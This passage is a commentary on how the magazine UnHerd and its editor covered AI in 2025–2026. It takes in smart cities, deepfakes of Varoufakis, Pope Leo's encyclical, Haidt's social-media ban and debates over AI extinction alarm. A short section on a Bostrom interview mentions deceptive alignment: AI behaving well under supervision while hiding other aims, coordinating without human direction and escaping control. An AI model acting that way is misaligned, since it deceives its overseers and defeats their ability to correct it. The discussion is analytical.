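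The 34-minute video has no segment on AI. According to UnHerd's timecodes, the longest segment, at eight and a half minutes, was about how declining literacy could undermine democracy, and another five minutes were about whether social media needs regulating. In between, the three men spent two minutes on whether they were just being reactionary "centrist dads". A later UnHerd review of Marriott's book calls the smartphone "the real villain" and dates the start of the decline to television, so chatbots can hardly have caused it. The reviewer does say that people will still need to read for some things, including "blindly obeying ChatGPT".

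The joke is connected to autonomy. Marriott thinks people are losing the ability to follow long, complicated prose. Someone who can't do that can't check a summary against the original, so they depend on whoever, or whatever, wrote the summary. A magazine that tells its readers to distrust the official version has a particular interest in readers who can get through an 800-page report.

In November Crawford returned to talk about smart cities, where sensors and software manage services such as traffic lights and rubbish collection. UnHerd's *The truth about 'Smart Cities'* (2025) describes a "creeping tyranny" that treats human unpredictability as a "bug", and warns of cars that companies could slow down remotely. The description also mentions the "Blade Runners", who destroy the cameras that enforce London's charge on polluting vehicles.

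Crawford set out the argument in an essay for UnHerd the next day. If people can be coaxed into driverless cars, he writes, a central system can monitor and coordinate their movements. He contrasts this with a guard chasing skateboarders out of a plaza. Because the guard is a person, the skaters can argue with him, run away or come back tomorrow, and the chase is part of the fun. When software keeps order, the decision has already been made elsewhere, without the skaters' involvement.

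Crawford says the issue is sovereignty. His main example is the district that Google's Sidewalk Labs planned for Toronto, with sensors throughout to record what residents did. He grants that such data could help a city predict demand for heat and manage its streets. But the company had to keep the data secret to make money from it, so it would have known things about the city that the city's own government did not. The project ended in 2020 after local opposition over privacy, though Crawford thinks the opposition was really about who owned the data.

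Crawford is less reliable on history. He writes that Le Corbusier designed Brasília and that it quickly became a ghost town, but Lúcio Costa planned it and it is now one of Brazil's largest cities, so people evidently can live in a city built to a planner's vision. His point about the guard still holds, and it doesn't depend on any advance in AI, because a fairly stupid system poses the same problem if nobody can appeal against it. Crawford worries much more about being governed by nobody in particular than about a superintelligence that wipes out the human race.

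Varoufakis had a more personal complaint when he spoke to Sayers at the end of December. Hundreds of deepfakes, videos in which AI imitates a real person's face and voice, showed him on YouTube and social media giving talks he had never given. *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say* (Varoufakis, 2026) describes how he found out. A colleague congratulated him on a talk, and he watched a couple of minutes of it, wondering when he had recorded it, before he noticed that it showed him at his desk in Athens in a blue shirt that had never left his house on an island.

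Varoufakis filled in forms asking Google, Meta and others to remove the videos. Some came down after a week or more but reappeared at once under other names, and he gave up within days. Supporters wrote to ask whether he had really said these things, while opponents shared the videos as proof that he was an idiot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1331* lists the videos as "purported" deepfakes. Varoufakis fits them into his theory of technofeudalism, arguing that people who already own none of the data they produce have now lost ownership of their faces to the tech companies.

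Sayers had objected when Facebook removed claims about the origin of the virus. Removing a fake Varoufakis talk is far easier to justify, because a platform can simply ask him whether he gave it, while nobody knew in 2021 where the virus came from.

The two men then discussed what happens when nobody can trust a recording. UnHerd's *The deepfake era has begun* (2025) suggests that people might start to judge arguments purely on their merits, or that only the elite might get reliable information while everyone else gets fabrications. Varoufakis finds some hope in the first possibility. He calls it *isegoria*, an Athenian principle that he defines as the right to have your views judged seriously regardless of who you are. He complains that chatbots wrongly told him the word means equality of speech or the freedom to address the assembly, although historians generally define it that way.

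The hope is realistic for arguments but not for evidence. A viewer can weigh a case for taxing Amazon without knowing who is making it. But some of the fakes showed Varoufakis commenting on a coup in Venezuela, and a viewer in London can't work out what happened in Caracas just by thinking carefully. He has to trust a witness, and he needs to know that the witness exists.

Somebody would therefore have to certify which recordings are real, and anyone who has fought the Global Disinformation Index will ask who would do it. Varoufakis expects the platforms to put digital seals on their own speech and leave everyone else's in doubt. He proposes taking the platforms into social ownership, but somebody would still have to control the seals.

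## 2026: regulation, the divided Right and the charge of elite alarmism

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching), much of it about AI. *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish) reports that he launched it at the Vatican beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A week later Sayers discussed the encyclical on his programme with Michael Knowles, a commentator at the conservative Daily Wire, and Sohrab Ahmari, UnHerd's US editor.

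### The Pope and the regulators

Sayers had asked Kingsnorth the previous autumn whether AI was a kind of evil force. *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (Richards, 2026) quotes Leo as writing that technology isn't "inherently evil" but is "never neutral" either, because it takes on the character of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the launch, explained that Leo also rejects the hope that AI will "save" us by freeing us from human limits, because those limits are part of how people learn compassion.

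According to New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026), Leo also warns that AI will not benefit everyone if only a few powerful people build and control it. None of these warnings is about extinction, and the Pope's position is closer to Varoufakis's than to Yudkowsky's.

Pope Leo's remedy is the awkward part for UnHerd. He wants to "disarm" AI, which means taking it out of military and commercial rivalry and putting it under rigorous international regulation, according to *Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026), a blog post based on NPR's report.

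The summary of UnHerd's *Will Pope Leo divide the Right?* (2026) describes a discussion about splits in the American populist Right over global technology regulation, transnational governance and the Trump administration's relations with the Vatican. It doesn't attribute a position to either guest or mention any concession by Sayers. It shows that the programme treated the encyclical as a political event and focused more on its effect on the right-wing coalition than on whether Leo was right about AI.

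In an article published the week before, Ahmari (2026) argued that the encyclical "only incidentally concerns the promise and peril of the AI revolution". The Catholic Herald (2026) summarised his reading as a defence of "unfashionable universalism", opposed both to technocrats who flatten everyone into sameness and to tribes that have nothing in common. On that reading, a Catholic conservative could welcome the encyclical without having a view on AI.

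The split was real. An essay on the University of Notre Dame's Contending Modernities site presented the encyclical as directly opposed to the technological ideology behind Trumpism. In Britain, Michael Gove, the former Conservative minister who edits The Spectator, celebrated Leo's warning in the magazine (*The Pope's AI warning*).

Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about Leo, told Lawfare that the letter is best read as opposing centralised power, not technology. An UnHerd reader could agree with that and still object to the remedy, because an international regulator would centralise power too. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* puts this worry best, arguing that states acting to prevent a catastrophe can hide their failures behind secrecy or call them necessary, and that bodies set up in a panic may prove permanent. The article adds that Covid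 gives "little reason to be confident" that regulators would resist politics and mission creep. Sayers made a similar point about emergency powers in 2021.

Someone can consistently distrust both the companies and the regulators, but if no public body is allowed to restrain the companies, they will set their own limits. Choosing between the two depends on whether a bad institution or a bad machine would be harder to undo, and on how likely each is. A general suspicion of authority can't settle that choice, because it applies to both sides.

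### Haidt and the tightening noose

In July Sayers discussed a similar choice with Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who campaigns to keep under-16s off social media. The British prime minister had said he wanted a ban, and many on the Right saw it as a route to censorship. UnHerd published the transcript under Sayers's byline, which makes it useful evidence of whether he had become more favourable to state limits on technology.

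Haidt mainly argued that governments should regulate the design of platforms rather than their content. He agreed that a government that judges what people may say is a nightmare. He wanted governments to limit features such as night-time notifications and contact with anonymous strangers, and to make platforms check the age of anyone opening an account. A phone that already stores its owner's age would send a yes or no, and nobody would have to show a passport.

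Sayers objected that children share devices and can open a browser on the family laptop. He then argued from the other side, asking why, if the state was going to do this, it shouldn't do so "in a draconian way that actually works". Haidt said Australia had been right to start softly, and that countries that followed could go "harder and harder" as the technology and public support improved.

Sayers said this implied "a gradually tightening noose", which was exactly what conspiracists feared. Haidt replied that the rising standard would apply to the companies, not to children or speech. That's a fair distinction, although a rule that binds a platform also binds its users. Haidt conceded that governments sometimes do work the way Sayers described.

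Sayers attributed nearly all his objections to other people: the Right, a civil liberties campaigner, and conservatives who prefer to leave such choices to parents. His last question was about an imaginary conservative who had lived through "draconian curtailments" during Covid, had seen governments and social media companies conspire to censor legitimate speech, and wanted no more virtuous-sounding bans. These views are much like those in Sayers's own articles on lockdown and Facebook.

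Sayers never said whether Haidt had persuaded him. The headline, "Why the Right should support the social media ban", is Haidt's case and not necessarily the editor's. The podcast summary goes a little further and describes age checks on devices as "a viable solution" where parental controls fail. This is modest evidence that Sayers would consider a restriction on technology sympathetically, provided it didn't restrict speech.

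Only Haidt brought up AI. He said the public mood was turning against the technology companies "especially because of AI", and that a "job apocalypse" was coming. Sayers asked whether an American government would really accept a hit to the economy, and didn't pursue the AI point.

Haidt's distinction would apply quite well to AI. A limit on the computing power a company may use to train a model restricts a machine, not an opinion, so it ought to trouble a free-speech editor less than Facebook's fact-checkers did. But his method of starting with a weak law and improving it would not suit AI. Australia could do this because a child who gets round the law this year can be protected by a better one next year. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, there could be no chance to correct the first failure.

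### Sayers interviews Bostrom

AI was hardly visible in Sayers's interviews that spring. UnHerd describes his April conversation with McGilchrist as about myth, religion and the left hemisphere, and doesn't mention AI. Later that month he published an interview with Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury. Its headline, "The diabolical is everywhere", doesn't mention AI either.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of building large models there and at OpenAI. Duncan (2026) wrote in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that readers who had only recently begun to worry about AI and the end of the world were probably doing so because of Coxon's resignation letter.

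Sayers then interviewed Nick Bostrom, whom Florence Read had interviewed in 2023. The episode, "The truth about the AI panic", is undated, but it probably dates from September, because UnHerd lists it between an episode about a German state election and McGilchrist's appearance at the UnHerd Club on 24 September. According to the summary, they considered whether the warnings from industry insiders reflected "genuine existential fears or commercial strategy". They also discussed deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well under supervision while hiding other aims, and whether AI systems could coordinate without human direction.

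This is the most direct treatment of existential risk in Sayers's interviews. He had offered Kingsnorth a choice between "excitable rhetoric" and an evil spirit, while the discussion with Bostrom covered how a machine might escape control. The word "panic" in the title suggests that people were overreacting, but the summary devotes as much space to the technical dangers as to the suspicion about motives, and it doesn't show which way Sayers leaned. The choice between fear and strategy is also too simple, because an executive can be sincerely frightened, profit from saying so, and still be wrong.

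The advertisement for McGilchrist's UnHerd event, *Can AI rival the human soul?* (2026), included the question of whether AI could "overtake its creators". He had been a guest five months earlier for an interview whose billing did not mention AI, but this event was to be almost entirely about it.

Soon afterwards Sayers spoke to Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, about engineered pandemics and how AI could speed up gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. People with a laboratory and a capable AI assistant could create this danger without a rogue superintelligence, and it is much closer to the subject that made Sayers's programme well known. The episodes that UnHerd lists after that, up to mid-November, cover French debt, the American midterms and the resignation of the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and none is about AI as a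 threat to humanity.

### "Elite boondoggle"

The bluntest case against AI alarm appeared in The Spectator, UnHerd's sister magazine, which published *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) two days before the encyclical. The New World's *AI isn’t a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young* identifies the Spectator article's author as Young, a Conservative peer.

Young had watched *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns that people will soon be at the mercy of a superior intelligence. He called such warnings "yet another elite boondoggle". He argued that founders, academics and failed politicians can use them to become public intellectuals, and that educated liberals enjoy them because they like prophecies of doom in which capitalists are the villains. In his view, the proposed solution of more regulators, think tanks and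 ethics boards also means more jobs for those same liberals. Young thought AI doom had replaced climate alarm, which had lost its audience.

His timing is off. In December 2023, spiked (2023) was already complaining about elite terror of AI, and it compared the consequences of mocking that terror to those of questioning "existential" climate change. If doubting climate alarm could still damage a career, the market for climate alarm had not collapsed. Bostrom had been writing about the dangers of AI for years by then.

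If Young is right about everybody's motives, we have good reason to check the warnings carefully, look at who funds them and be wary of solutions that enrich the people proposing them. But we still wouldn't know whether a superintelligence would escape control, because that depends on how such systems work, not on who sits on the ethics boards.

Young also makes arguments that aren't about motive. He thinks AI built on language models will never be more than very good at particular tasks. He points out that people panicked about the printing press and television, and that Al Gore wrongly predicted an Arctic without summer ice by 2014. He also argues that companies will take care without new laws, because a rogue chatbot would destroy their businesses. This last argument is the weakest, because a company can lose no more than its own value and everyone else would bear the rest of the damage.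 It therefore has too little reason to be careful, and even less if it fears that a rival will build the technology first.

Critics on the other side of politics make a different accusation. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, thinks that cult-like beliefs from Silicon Valley have become "settled fact in mainstream discourse", a complaint about consensus that would fit UnHerd's own mission statement. The day after the encyclical, UnHerd (2026) ran an article that borrowed the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", meaning dire warnings about a technology that really serve as publicity for it. Ball therefore attributes the story of doom to Big Tech, whereas Young sees it as an attack on Big Tech. These views are compatible if the large companies want regulation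 that small rivals cannot afford, which Young also suspects.

Yet the industry has strong reasons to play danger down. Maréchal describes SpaceX's pitch to investors before its stock market flotation in June, which leaned on the claim that AI was about to surpass human intelligence. The appeal was the prospect of a machine that would solve humanity's problems rather than end humanity. Warnings can also create legal risk. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, wrote in September that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. An executive who says publicly that his product might kill everyone gives prosecutors useful evidence. Because the industry has incentives both to play danger up and to play it down, its warnings and reassurances prove little by themselves.

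Coxon's case is a bit different because he gave up his job. That makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

### What UnHerd's other writers made of it

Khan's remark comes from Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), which UnHerd published on 25 September. Lind noted that Khan and Donald Trump had both concluded that existing law was nearly enough. He agreed, arguing that there is no "one" AI. He described it as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence, each of which already has regulators.

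This is sensible for a faulty medical chatbot. It works less well for a general model that companies use in all those fields, and laws that punish harm after it happens are no help against extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce them.

A week earlier the magazine had published Kathleen Stock's *The cult of AI armageddon* (2026). Stock, whose work the Global Disinformation Index had cited against UnHerd, reported a growing suspicion that the worry about scheming machines was a "psyop". Her evidence was the AI companies' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Anthropic had taken millions from the movement's billionaires, and Stock argued that effective altruist ethics permit the odd lie for the greater good. But people who sincerely feared AI would also fund a company that promised to be careful, so the funding is not evidence of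 a psyop.

In November UnHerd ran Tom Ough's "The threat of AI apocalypse", whose headline at least treats the threat as real. Ough had already written about Bostrom and the closure of his Oxford institute in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Sayers does not necessarily share these writers' opinions. He has not made Young's argument or Lind's comparison with Covid in his own name. The closest he has come is discussing the question about commercial strategy with Bostrom.

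Lind's headline writer presented Covid as an overreaction, but The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) presented it as a warning that people ignored. The article compared London in September to London in February 2020, when everything looked ordinary but something terrible was on its way.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Bregman (2026) suggests a better way to choose, by asking who has been right. He used to agree with critics who called AI a con, until he noticed that they kept predicting it would stop improving and it kept improving, while the people who sounded mad had a good record. Sayers applied the same test to epidemiologists. The test counts heavily against Young's view that language models will stall. But the record covers only how fast AI has advanced, and nobody has yet been able to test the prediction that it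 will kill us. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, likewise separates AI safety from AI doom.

### Is alarm an elite view?

In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) agrees with Young on one point, that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people "have bigger problems".

Haidt had given Sayers a different picture of the public in July. In UnHerd's transcript, he described a "huge tech lash" in America and said people were sceptical of the industry's promises about AI because it had misled parents about social media and then about classroom technology. He thought people in developing countries were keener. This is a campaigner's impression, not a survey, and the only threat from AI he named was to jobs.

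Robbins and Haidt could both be right. Someone can resent AI because it may take their job, yet worry about the rent far more often than about the end of the world. In that case, Young's charge might apply to the predictions of extinction, but it would not apply to the wider unease about AI, because parents who feel that technology companies have already fooled them twice would be suspicious without seeing a documentary.
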